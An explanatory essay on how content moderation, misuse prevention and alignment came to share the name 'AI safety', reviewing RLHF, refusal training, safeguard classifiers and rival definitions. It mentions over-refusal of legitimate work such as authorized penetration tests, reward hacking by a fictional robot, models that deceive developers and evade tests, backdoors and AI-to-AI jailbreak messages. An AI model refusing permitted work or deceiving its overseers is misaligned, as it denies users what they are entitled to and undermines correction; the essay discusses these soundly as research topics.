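# Content Moderation, Misuse Prevention and the Scope of AI Safety Research

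## What content moderation, misuse prevention and alignment are, and how all three came to be called AI safety

Companies that sell AI chatbots stop them from producing hateful, sexual, criminal or dangerous material, and they call this work safety. AI safety is also the name of a research field that grew out of a different worry, that very capable AI systems might pursue aims nobody intended. Researchers disagree over whether restricting a chatbot's content belongs in that field. Some use "AI safety" broadly, for all work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, while others use it narrowly, for work aimed chiefly at catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems.

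The disagreement matters in practice. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and who is heard as an expert when politicians discuss the subject.

### Basic terms

Content moderation means deciding what an AI system may produce or discuss, and enforcing that decision. Misuse prevention means stopping people from using an AI system to harm others, by anything from fraud to weapons. Catastrophic misuse is misuse that could cause mass casualties or comparable damage, such as getting help with a biological weapon. Alignment is the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers or users intend.

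Content moderation and misuse prevention overlap, but they are not the same. A chatbot that declines to write erotica for an adult is moderating content, even though nobody would be hurt. Tracing a propaganda campaign across hundreds of accounts is misuse prevention, and each post might look unobjectionable on its own. Whether alignment helps prevent misuse depends on whose intentions the system follows. A system that did exactly what its user wanted would also help a criminal, so alignment with users does nothing to prevent misuse. But if the designers intend the system to refuse criminals, each refusal is also a small success of alignment. Much of the argument over the scope of AI safety research is about how much importance to give that success.

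Harm can also come about through accident, misalignment or misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the first two with a fictional robot that cleans offices. Suppose the robot learned its job on factory floors and damages an office by using the harsh cleaning materials that worked there. This is an accident, because the robot had the right goal but its training did not suit an office. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess and disables its own vision to get the reward, this is misalignment, because it is pursuing an aim its designers did not intend. Misuse requires no fault in the system. If a person gets a chatbot to help plan a bank robbery, the chatbot has done what its user asked, and a more capable chatbot would have produced a better plan. Amodei and colleagues counted both robot cases as accidents because they used the word for any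 unintended harm from poor design, so in their vocabulary misalignment is one cause of accidents.

### How a chatbot handles a harmful request and its harmless lookalike

A thief might ask a chatbot for working code to exploit a flaw in a hospital's record system. A security tester hired by the hospital to find such flaws could send the same message. Either request would have to pass through several layers of restrictions before getting an answer. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has publicly described most of the layers it uses.

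The top layer is a usage policy, a company's published rules on what people may do with its models. A thief and a tester are easy to tell apart at this layer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to exploit vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorization and expressly permits testing that the owner has authorized. The same list of universal prohibitions also covers biological weapons, attacks on power grids, incitement to hatred, phishing, fake reviews, plagiarism and erotic chat. A single team, Safeguards, enforces all of these prohibitions. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary on the third-party site ConductAtlas.

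A developer can also filter the text a model will learn from before training it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that Ngo and colleagues published in 2021. Researchers write a set of trigger phrases, use a language model to find the documents most likely to lead to those phrases, and delete those documents. Models trained on the remaining text produced less harmful output but were slightly worse at modelling language in general. Using this method to filter out text about hacking would leave the model with less information about exploits, which would hinder security testers as much as thieves.

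Next comes refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests of certain kinds. A language model fresh from its initial training only continues text in the way that web pages tend to continue, and it has no particular reason to decline anything. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI carried out in three steps:

1. Contractors write examples of good answers to a range of prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
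2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, contractors rank the answers, and the developers train a separate "reward model" to predict the rankings.
3. The chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that it earns higher scores.

The second step rests on a simple piece of mathematics. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, adapted it from a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The reward model gives each candidate a score r, and the scores imply a probability that a person will prefer candidate A to candidate B:

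P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Equal scores imply even odds, and a two-point lead for A implies that people will choose it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the implied probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't specify what people should prefer, so the reward model will give higher scores to whatever its raters favour, whether that is polite answers, accurate answers or refusals.

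In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used this freedom to teach refusals at Anthropic. They collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for ordinary help and picked the better of two replies. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into toxic language or into helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, so that the researchers could train against it. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of judgment did much worse than chance on the other, because a reply that helps a bank robber is harmful, and a reply that refuses everything is harmless but useless. Training on a mixture worked far better, and larger reward models could handle both kinds of judgment at once. Some conflict remained, and it affects the tester, whose words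 are identical to the thief's. The model can treat the two differently only if something else in the conversation distinguishes them. When a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, researchers call it over-refusal.

While the model writes its answer, other models called safeguard classifiers screen inputs or outputs and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once, each a version of Claude set up to detect one type of violation. When a classifier flags a request for malware, the system can give the main model extra instructions to steer its reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. These safeguards may well block the tester. Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards* acknowledges that Claude may block authorized penetration tests, and it invites security professionals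 to apply for verified access with adjusted safeguards. The classifiers therefore stop some requests that the rules allow, and Anthropic tells users in the policy itself that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

The last layer applies to the account. A thief who keeps trying may get a warning, then slower service, then a ban. Investigators at Anthropic also use software that summarizes many conversations and analyses the summaries, which can expose an influence operation whose individual messages pass every other check. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. The number of bans is a poor measure of dangerous use because it includes people who broke the terms of service or connected from unsupported countries.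 The 3% is also not the rate of mistaken bans, because most banned users never appealed.

### How two lineages came to share a name

The people who first wrote about AI safety would not have counted any of these layers as part of it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom argued that its arrival could turn out extremely well or catastrophically, and that alignment research therefore had to come first. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and drive humanity extinct.

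*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* carried this concern into mainstream machine learning in June 2016. Its authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Announcing the paper, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and asked for research grounded in real systems. Amodei and colleagues accordingly set out five problems that researchers could begin to test, each with its version of the cleaning robot:

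- avoiding side effects (the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route);
- avoiding reward hacking (it blinds itself, or hides the mess);
- scalable oversight (it must learn to bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, though it can seldom ask the owners);
- safe exploration (it tries out mopping strategies, and should not try a wet mop on an electrical socket);
- robustness to distributional shift (it moves from one kind of workplace to another).

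*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that people often called reducing the risk of accidents "AI safety" in public discussions. Near the end, it lists fairness, privacy, security and "abuse", its word for misuse, as related problems, and says that many of them overlap with accidents. It also mentions offensive text briefly, in an example of a language model that fails on unfamiliar inputs. The paper therefore does not fully support either side of the later dispute, because it treats misuse as outside its subject but closely related to it, and does not limit that subject to superintelligence.

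Definitions of AI safety continued to vary afterwards. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines the field by its focus on "long-term risks" from artificial general intelligence, while citing *Concrete Problems* as the field's landmark. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined the field more broadly, to include the monitoring of AI systems and their effects on society.

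The other lineage begins with social media. Platforms that publish whatever their users write have to deal with terrorist propaganda, child abuse material and hate speech, and the departments that write and enforce the rules are called trust and safety. They automated early. According to Google's figures, cited in Hou and Green's *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), automatic flags prompted the review of more than 90% of the videos that YouTube removed from April to June 2022. AI companies adopted many of these methods. Anthropic compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material and runs an appeals process. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a mixture of proactive detection and user reports, under a European law written with online platforms in mind.

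Academic AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI in use, also contributed to this work. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers tend to blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame social and technical systems that reproduce old inequities, and ask whose values the objective represents. Research on the harms of language models gave developers a list of things to prevent: toxic and biased text, misinformation, and leaks of private data.

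Chatbots brought the three fields together because a method from alignment research turned out to be good at producing a presentable product. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, had developed learning from human feedback for video games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback. They presented the work as a step towards solving misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and it did not address offensive language.

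Five years later OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, a language model. Ouyang and colleagues reasoned that a model built to predict web text is misaligned to the extent that this objective differs from following instructions "helpfully and safely". On this view, toxic output is an alignment failure, as is ignoring an instruction. Contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The new models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. However, they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible, because they were better at following instructions. The team had not yet trained its models to refuse, but noted that the same techniques could do that too.

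Bai and colleagues did so within weeks, and "harmless" joined "helpful" and "honest" as a goal of alignment training. Anthropic soon used the three words in its rules for customers. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) opens by calling safety core to the company's mission and asks customers to build on its products "in a harmless, helpful, and honest way". The three adjectives now also head Anthropic's *Safeguards*, a collection of help pages on warnings, appeals and the reporting of child abuse material. Hou and Green also apply the idea of alignment to content moderation on social media, which they analyse as an alignment problem in which the values of companies, users and nations conflict. Not everyone welcomed the merging of these fields. Christiano himself came to worry that inoffensive chatbots would damage alignment's reputation, and some governments have since dropped "safety" from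 the names of their AI institutes.

### What the evidence has to settle

This history explains why content moderation, misuse prevention and alignment share a name, but fields can share a tool without being the same field. Whether the three form a single field by definition depends on what purpose the term "AI safety" should serve, which is open to argument. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who favour the broad sense of the term, would count all three as AI safety.

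Researchers have to test by experiment whether work on one of the three helps with another, an effect they call transfer. For example, a model that learns to refuse the thief's request for exploit code may or may not also become less likely to cheat on a task when nobody is checking. Ouyang and colleagues gave a reason for hope when they argued that researchers can learn quickly which alignment techniques work by using them on deployed models. They also conceded that this does not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

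It also matters whether the activities compete for people, attention and money. If they do, work on erotic chat leaves less time for work on misalignment, and a wide definition of the field could hide the loss. If companies pay for content moderation out of budgets that would never have gone to alignment, the shared name costs alignment researchers little funding.

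## Arguments over what should count as AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad sense of "AI safety" through what philosophers call conceptual engineering, which means deciding what purpose a term should serve and then looking for the meaning that serves it best. Most arguments about a definition start instead from how people already use the word.

### Three definitions and two tests

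They compare three definitions:

- On the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.
- On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future AI systems.
- On the Engineering Conception, a project belongs to the field to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. Safety engineers identify the hazards in a system, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to lower the total risk.

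The Safety Conception is the broad sense of AI safety, and the Catastrophic Conception is close to the narrow sense. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked but act as though something narrower were true. One of their examples is the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which first defines the field as covering accidents, misuse and other harms, then describes it as particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. They want people to act on the broad definition. AI companies would then stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, research on social harms would appear in the same venues as research on catastrophes, and safety funders would consider projects that make no claim about catastrophe.

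On their account, a good definition should explain why the research that everyone already calls AI safety forms a single field, and it should help reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

On the first purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers attack the models, tune them with human feedback, or try to work out what happens inside them, and none of these methods is specific to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text of both kinds. A definition that included research on the instructions but not on the hate speech would hide this common cause. The Engineering Conception covers the experiments but leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, even though that work helped to found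 the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini generalize from these cases that any definition narrower than theirs would split up research that belongs together, and any wider one would admit unrelated projects.

The Safety Conception excludes some research. Studies of who may legitimately hold power over AI, or of justice for people an algorithm has wronged, mostly pursue goals other than reducing harm. The definition also classifies projects by their aims, which has an odd consequence for content moderation. Research on a hate speech filter counts as AI safety because hateful output is one of the harms that Harding and Kirk-Giannini list. But research on stopping a chatbot from writing erotica for an adult counts only if the researchers are trying to spare somebody harm, and not if they are protecting the company's brand.

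On the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by how much it can expect each to reduce harm from AI, and politicians consult experts according to how much those experts know about reducing that harm. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harms from future systems count. The Engineering Scenario counts all harms but admits only engineering methods. Because of these restrictions, the last two communities will sometimes choose a less useful project over a more useful one.

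Research on existing systems is easier to do and check, but under the Catastrophic Conception it counts as AI safety only if somebody adds the premise that lessons from today's models will carry over to later ones. Two teams could run much the same experiments, and only the team that wrote a paragraph about future systems would be doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping. They also worry that developers could talk about distant catastrophes to seem responsible while resisting effective regulation.

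An obvious worry about defining AI safety broadly is that catastrophic risks would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that these risks would lose only their automatic priority. They argue that if preventing catastrophes is the best way to reduce harm, an honest ranking will still put it first, and if it isn't, a community that puts it first is making people less safe. They suspect that it isn't the best way, which is unlikely to reassure people who have this worry.

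### Whether a broad name would produce that ranking

The comparison between the communities is close to true by definition. Let V(S) be the largest expected reduction in harm that a fixed budget can buy from a set of projects S. If C is a smaller set inside S, then

V(C) ≤ V(S)

because any selection of projects from C is also available to someone choosing from S. This holds for any restriction whatever, including sensible ones such as a specialism in medical AI. It would count against the Safety Conception too if the purpose were to reduce harm in general, since a funder with a free hand could compare AI projects with malaria nets. Harding and Kirk-Giannini avoid that result by making harm from AI the purpose at the start.

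But the inequality describes perfect rankings, and a name does not produce a ranking. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that concepts affect harm only indirectly, through the decisions people make. The relevant comparison is therefore between the decisions people would actually make under a broad name and under a narrow one. There are several reasons to doubt that a broad name would bring those decisions close to the ideal.

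There is no agreed measure of expected harm. Suppose a project lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by one in a million. Its expected benefit is 1,000 lives. An evaluator who thinks the true figure is one in a billion will credit it with a single life, and experiments on present systems may not settle who is right. A project that corrects a bank's loan model prevents a different kind of harm, which evaluators would have to convert into the same units to compare the two projects. Risk thresholds, the levels of risk that a society is willing to accept, have partly addressed this problem for older technologies. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace such thresholds to the first risk analyses of nuclear systems, and observe that governments have yet to agree on any for AI. Until they do, a ranking of projects will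 depend heavily on who makes it.

Evaluators also tend to favour what they can measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count the ease of assessing work on present systems in favour of the Safety Conception, but it could equally distort the ranking. A committee can track a drop in a toxicity score but has no comparable number for work on systems that do not exist yet, however valuable that work may be.

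Even the direction of a project's effect can be unclear. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) that checking whether purely technical research will help or hinder humanity requires some model of how people, businesses and governments will use it. For instance, an AI that obeys its user can help that user build an unsafe AI. Under the Safety Conception, a project counts as AI safety because of its aims, but ranking projects requires knowing their effects.

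Finally, the people doing the ranking would have to take each other's priorities seriously. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who once thought the two terms were nearly synonymous and then learned that the communities "despise each other". Roytburg and Miller found that the two groups mostly write papers with their own members. A shared name might slowly change that, or it might become another source of conflict.

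Using the name "AI safety" narrowly probably does less harm than the Catastrophic Scenario suggests, because other communities also work on AI. Research on loan bias, for example, continues under the name of AI ethics. The narrow use does harm when an excluded project fits in no other field, or when politicians want advice on "AI safety" and invite only people who study extinction. Kasirzadeh (2025) similarly complains in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the work of safety and system engineers. The second half of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is therefore weaker than the first. Their points about common causes and gatekeeping are sound even without the assumption of perfect rankings.

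### The case for separate names

In March 2024, Albergotti interviewed several opponents of the broad sense of AI safety for the news site Semafor, in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024). That week, a committee advising the White House held a panel on what AI safety should include. Yudkowsky said that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to use it to make fair loans need different names, because it is usually wiser "to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit long focused on existential risks, asked people to be more precise and said that anyone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

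Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, called the confusion of terms deliberate. He thought it served people preoccupied with diversity, who he said were good at navigating bureaucracies. Yudkowsky guessed that bias researchers wanted to broaden any term for work on preventing extinction in order to stop that work. Neither supported his accusation in the article, and the broad definition could be sound even if its supporters had bad motives.

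How different the problems are depends on which two are compared. A loan model has no aims of its own and writes no text. Correcting it takes data on past applicants, a measure of fairness and knowledge of lending law, and little of that would help with a superintelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's pair, hate speech and bomb-making instructions, come from the same model, and developers suppress both with the same refusal training. Each side chose the pair that supported its position. Content moderation for chatbots is much closer to the second pair, at least in its methods.

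Albergotti sided with the critics, arguing by analogy that the US agency that protects workers from physical harm does not also have to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs or cut carbon emissions, and that no single body could do all of this. The analogy suits a government institute or a company team with a limited staff, but it is weaker for a research field, which has no shared staff to overload.

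The critics also argue that if content moderation and bioweapons prevention are both called safety, conservatives may dismiss both as "woke AI". Someone who attended the committee's meeting told Albergotti that content moderation is inherently political, unlike preventing bioweapons. Google's Gemini had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black, and advocates worried that such incidents would hurt the whole movement.

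David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, writes in *Alignment and safety, part one* that the Trump administration and technology interests used AI safety's association with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. This was easier because early safety work on language models had made racial and gender bias a major target. Krueger is not sure how well the tactic worked, and thinks the confusion has not done too much damage to the debate overall. No one can observe how a separately named field would have fared, but researchers who ask companies to slow down would probably have made enemies in the industry anyway.

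Some of the critics had already tried other names. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a post on a problem in "AI notkilleveryoneism" (MIRI, 2023), a term that excludes loan bias but has not caught on widely. Aguirre has followed his own advice about precision. His *Keep The Future Human* (2025) argues specifically against building artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports his warning that unchecked development could leave machines running civilization. His organization, the Future of Life Institute, has also kept the old name. In December 2026 the web page for its podcast *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever* listed an "AI Safety Index" among the institute's recent projects.

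### Whether the broad meaning came first

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the critics had the history backwards. She said academic researchers had first defined the problem of safe algorithmic systems, trust and safety teams at technology companies had built on their work, and both groups had understood safety broadly. She said the UK had tried to narrow the term in late 2023, when it announced an AI Safety Institute for technical issues with future advanced systems. At about the same time, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech calling for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities (Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*).

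This is right about American policy. Wang (2024) notes in *Contesting AI Safety* that the Blueprint's first principle was "Safe and Effective Systems" and that this principle covered discrimination and bias, a year before the UK announced its institute.

It is doubtful as an account of the phrase "AI safety". Krueger, a long-time member of the community that worries about extinction, says that community adopted the phrase around 2015, which he sees as an effort to gain legitimacy by including problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. A few years later, members popularized the term "AI existential safety" to counter the dilution. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want the same outcome as Nelson, write that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase. Research on harmful algorithms has its own history, but according to Albergotti, most of the people doing it considered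 themselves part of a different field until recently. Krueger's version is awkward for the critics too, because it means that the people who now object to a broad term helped to broaden it.

The older meaning of "AI safety" is not necessarily the better one. Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar gave a reason for preferring the broad meaning in a July 2023 article in *Science*. Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes the article as arguing against a narrow technical approach and for "sociotechnical" AI safety, which studies an AI system together with the larger social systems it is part of. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, Lazar and Nelson argue that people use unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy, so making advanced AI safe has to include protecting those values.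 They therefore wanted AI safety to use different methods as well as address more harms. They also go further than the Safety Conception in one respect, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave many questions about power and legitimacy to other fields.

Lazar tried to put this into practice in November 2023 by co-organizing a workshop that brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (Stanford HAI, 2024). Nelson has since moved the argument to the word "alignment". In the podcast conversation *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance*, Nelson and Green (2026) discuss young people who become attached to chatbots, which in some cases has led to self-harm or suicide. Nelson says these chatbots were aligned to some degree, because a given range of inputs produced fairly reliable outputs, but that the developers had not thought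 hard enough about the very human uses people would find for them, such as therapy and companionship.

Nelson calls this "thin alignment". "Thick alignment", a name adapted from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description", would raise such questions early and involve non-experts. Her model is the programme on ethical, legal and social implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project. She acknowledges that it did not stop a Chinese researcher from editing human genes, but says it had prepared the international community to condemn the act almost at once. The example is modest because it concerns a response to harm rather than its prevention. In the same conversation, Nelson describes AI safety as a subfield of computer science whose work on alignment is "narrow and technical". This is closer to her opponents' use of the term "AI safety" than to what she told Semafor.

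Others who share Nelson's concerns would rather avoid the word "safety". De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, caution researchers who study how people use computers against legitimizing the way companies talk about safety, and want to emphasize accountability, equity and justice instead. In 2023, Chen worried that the single label "safe AI" could narrow the range of solutions. A merger like the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose would therefore meet resistance from both communities.

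### Dividing safety from security by intent

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by whether anyone intends harm. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as its property of staying resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

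They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the computation, and if the result differs, he knows something went wrong. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and can compute a new checksum to match. To guard against her, Alice has to compute the number with a secret key she shares with Bob. A defence that works against accidents can therefore fail completely against an opponent, which is a practical reason to treat the two problems separately.

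The scheme does not classify misuse clearly. If the thief who wants exploit code for the hospital's record system tricks the chatbot into ignoring its restrictions (a jailbreak), that is an attack on the system and belongs to security. If the thief simply asks and the chatbot complies, the definition of safety does not cover the harm because it is intentional, and the definition of security does not clearly cover it because the thief has not attacked the AI system. Elsewhere in their paper, Lin and colleagues assign deliberate misuse to security. However, they also list content moderation filters among the tools of safety, and defences against jailbreaks among the tools of security. This would put the people who build a filter in a different field from the people who stop users from getting round it.

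Lin and colleagues concede much of this. They place misuse where the two fields meet and call for a single framework to manage both kinds of risk. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security. Casper raises a deeper objection in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, arguing that safety may not be a property of an AI system at all. The same code that helps a security tester is dangerous when a thief uses it.

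### Dropping the line between misuse and misalignment

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he notes that nearly everyone in the field draws this distinction, and argues that it made sense while AI systems were tools. Once they are agents, he argues, misusing one mostly means telling it to do something harmful on its own, and after that first step events unfold much as they would if the system had chosen the goal itself.

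Ngo supports this with pairs of similar technical problems. Developers use much the same infrastructure to monitor models for misalignment and users for misuse. A model that behaves well until it detects an opportunity to pursue other aims resembles a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted, because certain inputs radically change the behaviour of both. A concealed message from one AI that makes another misbehave is similar to a jailbreak, except that it comes from an AI instead of a human.

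Ngo also thinks the distinction misleads policymakers, because which actor is involved is what matters to them. If the threat is terrorists building a bioweapon with AI, restricting access to models looks wise. But he thinks states have built or would build most of the worst bioweapons, and they will have the models anyway, so wide access might help the defenders. A misaligned AI on a lone server in the Bahamas likewise poses a different problem from one that a major military has deployed widely. The essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) makes a similar point about control and distribution, which is that guarding against one bad outcome can make another more likely.

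Ngo suggests replacing the categories of misuse and misalignment with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power in illegitimate ways. Outsiders often don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

Ngo's parallels between misuse and misalignment are convincing for monitoring and detection, which deal with behaviour after it has begun. They are weaker for prevention, which has to deal with causes. A developer might remove a model's bad aims by training it differently, but can't retrain a criminal. *Alignment is not all you need* sets out the more usual view, that society can meet most misuse with existing measures, such as those against bioterrorism, whereas misalignment is a hard problem that people have worked on for years. Ngo's proposal also gives only limited support to the broad sense of AI safety. It groups catastrophic misuse with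 misalignment but leaves out most content moderation, since a user who wants racist jokes is not trying to seize power.

### Six projects under five definitions

The definitions differ on whether particular pieces of research count as AI safety. The marks for the six projects below are based on the wording of each definition, because none of the definitions' proponents graded these projects.

| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception | Safety or security, by intent | Misaligned coalitions |
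|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting racial bias in a loan model | In | Out | Depends on method | Safety | Out |
| A filter for sexual deepfakes | In | Out | In | Unclear | Out |
| A classifier that blocks help with bioweapons | In | In | In | Unclear | In |
| Adversarial robustness | In | Depends on framing | In | Security | Depends on use |
| Detecting deception by a model | In | In | In | Safety | In |
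| Theory of power-seeking | In | In | Out | Safety | In |

The Safety Conception includes all six, so anyone who adopts it still has to decide which to fund first. The other definitions shorten the list, but some of their exclusions are hard to defend.

The deepfake filter and the bioweapons classifier could be nearly the same software, trained on different examples and maintained by the same staff. The Catastrophic Conception separates them by the consequences of failure. That is reasonable for a funder who cares about mass casualties, but a researcher who found a better way to build such classifiers would be working on both. Even the bioweapons classifier is a doubtful case, since it guards a model that people use today and the definition refers to future systems. Sorting by intent gives no clear answer for either project because, as with the thief, the user means harm but may not have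 attacked the model.

Loan bias is a hard case for the Engineering Conception. A statistical audit for disparities between groups is recognizable as hazard identification. Interviews with rejected applicants might reveal more about the harm, but they would not count as engineering.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's charge of gatekeeping applies most directly to research on adversarial robustness. Two papers can report identical experiments, but under the Catastrophic Conception, a paper whose introduction mentions superintelligence counts as AI safety and one that mentions spam does not. Under Ngo's definition, the work counts if the defence would stop a group from seizing power, but not if it would only keep a chatbot polite.

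Deception by a model is the hardest case for the division by intent. Lin and colleagues assign misaligned objectives to safety and list only human adversaries: hackers, criminals, states and insiders. But a model that is trying to deceive its developers may also try to defeat the tests they use to catch it. The developers then face an adversary, and a test designed to catch accidents will not be enough.

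## Arguments over whether safety researchers should work on misuse

People who agree on what AI safety includes can still disagree about what the next researcher should work on. Paul Christiano's research on learning from human feedback became the basis of chatbot training, and in late 2022 he was running a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In a short post at the time, he argued that alignment is distinct from the uses companies make of it. Solving the technical problem would let developers decide whether their systems write sexual content or comment on politics. Different developers could then make different choices, customers could pick the AI they liked, and legislators could set limits. Christiano had opinions about these choices but did not think it was an alignment researcher's job to push them. He did want to push for one decision, that nobody should deploy a system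 with a significant risk of killing everyone. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10–20%.

Christiano worried that companies were using alignment methods to make extremely cautious chatbots. In the passage Casper quotes, he says that people frustrated by these chatbots may come to think of alignment as "making AI systems inoffensive" and turn against it as a whole. There were some early signs of this. Stability AI had delayed version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to retrain it without sexual images, and a reader of Christiano's post said many users had concluded they must train their own models. The reader's evidence was thin, since they knew of only one person who had bought a machine to do this and had heard rumours of another.

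Some critics within the field go further and call content filters safety theatre. They argue that a filter hides a model's offensive output without changing the model, so it reassures people without fixing anything. Users suspect that the company is protecting itself from lawsuits, which gives them another reason to dismiss everything called AI safety. These critics want companies to admit when liability is the real reason for a restriction. They would also rather remove material from the training data than block requests, because users resent a visible refusal more than a gap in what the model can do. Their evidence that the field's reputation has been damaged is mainly a few social media posts. Sceptics reply that the quarrel between safety and ethics researchers is much older than these filters, and that a model that will write violent threats on request needs some restriction, whatever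 it is called.

### Casper's reply and Christiano's answer

Casper accepted Christiano's worry but objected to treating work on existential risk as separate from work on near-term problems such as cybersecurity, bias, and the misuse of text and image generators. He argued that these problems matter in themselves and that solving them would produce tools and laws that people could adapt for higher stakes. For example, rules on discriminatory AI or on the misuse of image generators would require legal definitions of harm and ways to seek redress, and the resulting bureaucracy might later slow the release of more dangerous systems.

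Casper also thought the field needed allies. He found it "overwhelmingly clear" that AI safety lost more goodwill by ignoring near-term work than by making chatbots inoffensive, and cited conversations with sympathetic outsiders who had felt dismissed. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the people building AI regard bias researchers as scolds, and that existential safety researchers would gain influence with the builders by keeping their distance from bias researchers. Neither supported these claims with data. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* offers some support for Casper. In it, David Krueger says that until recently most academics wrote the field off as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models, compares their suspicion to what one feels towards a religious recruiter. But this suspicion is about the field's beliefs and manner, so working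 on misuse might not remove it.

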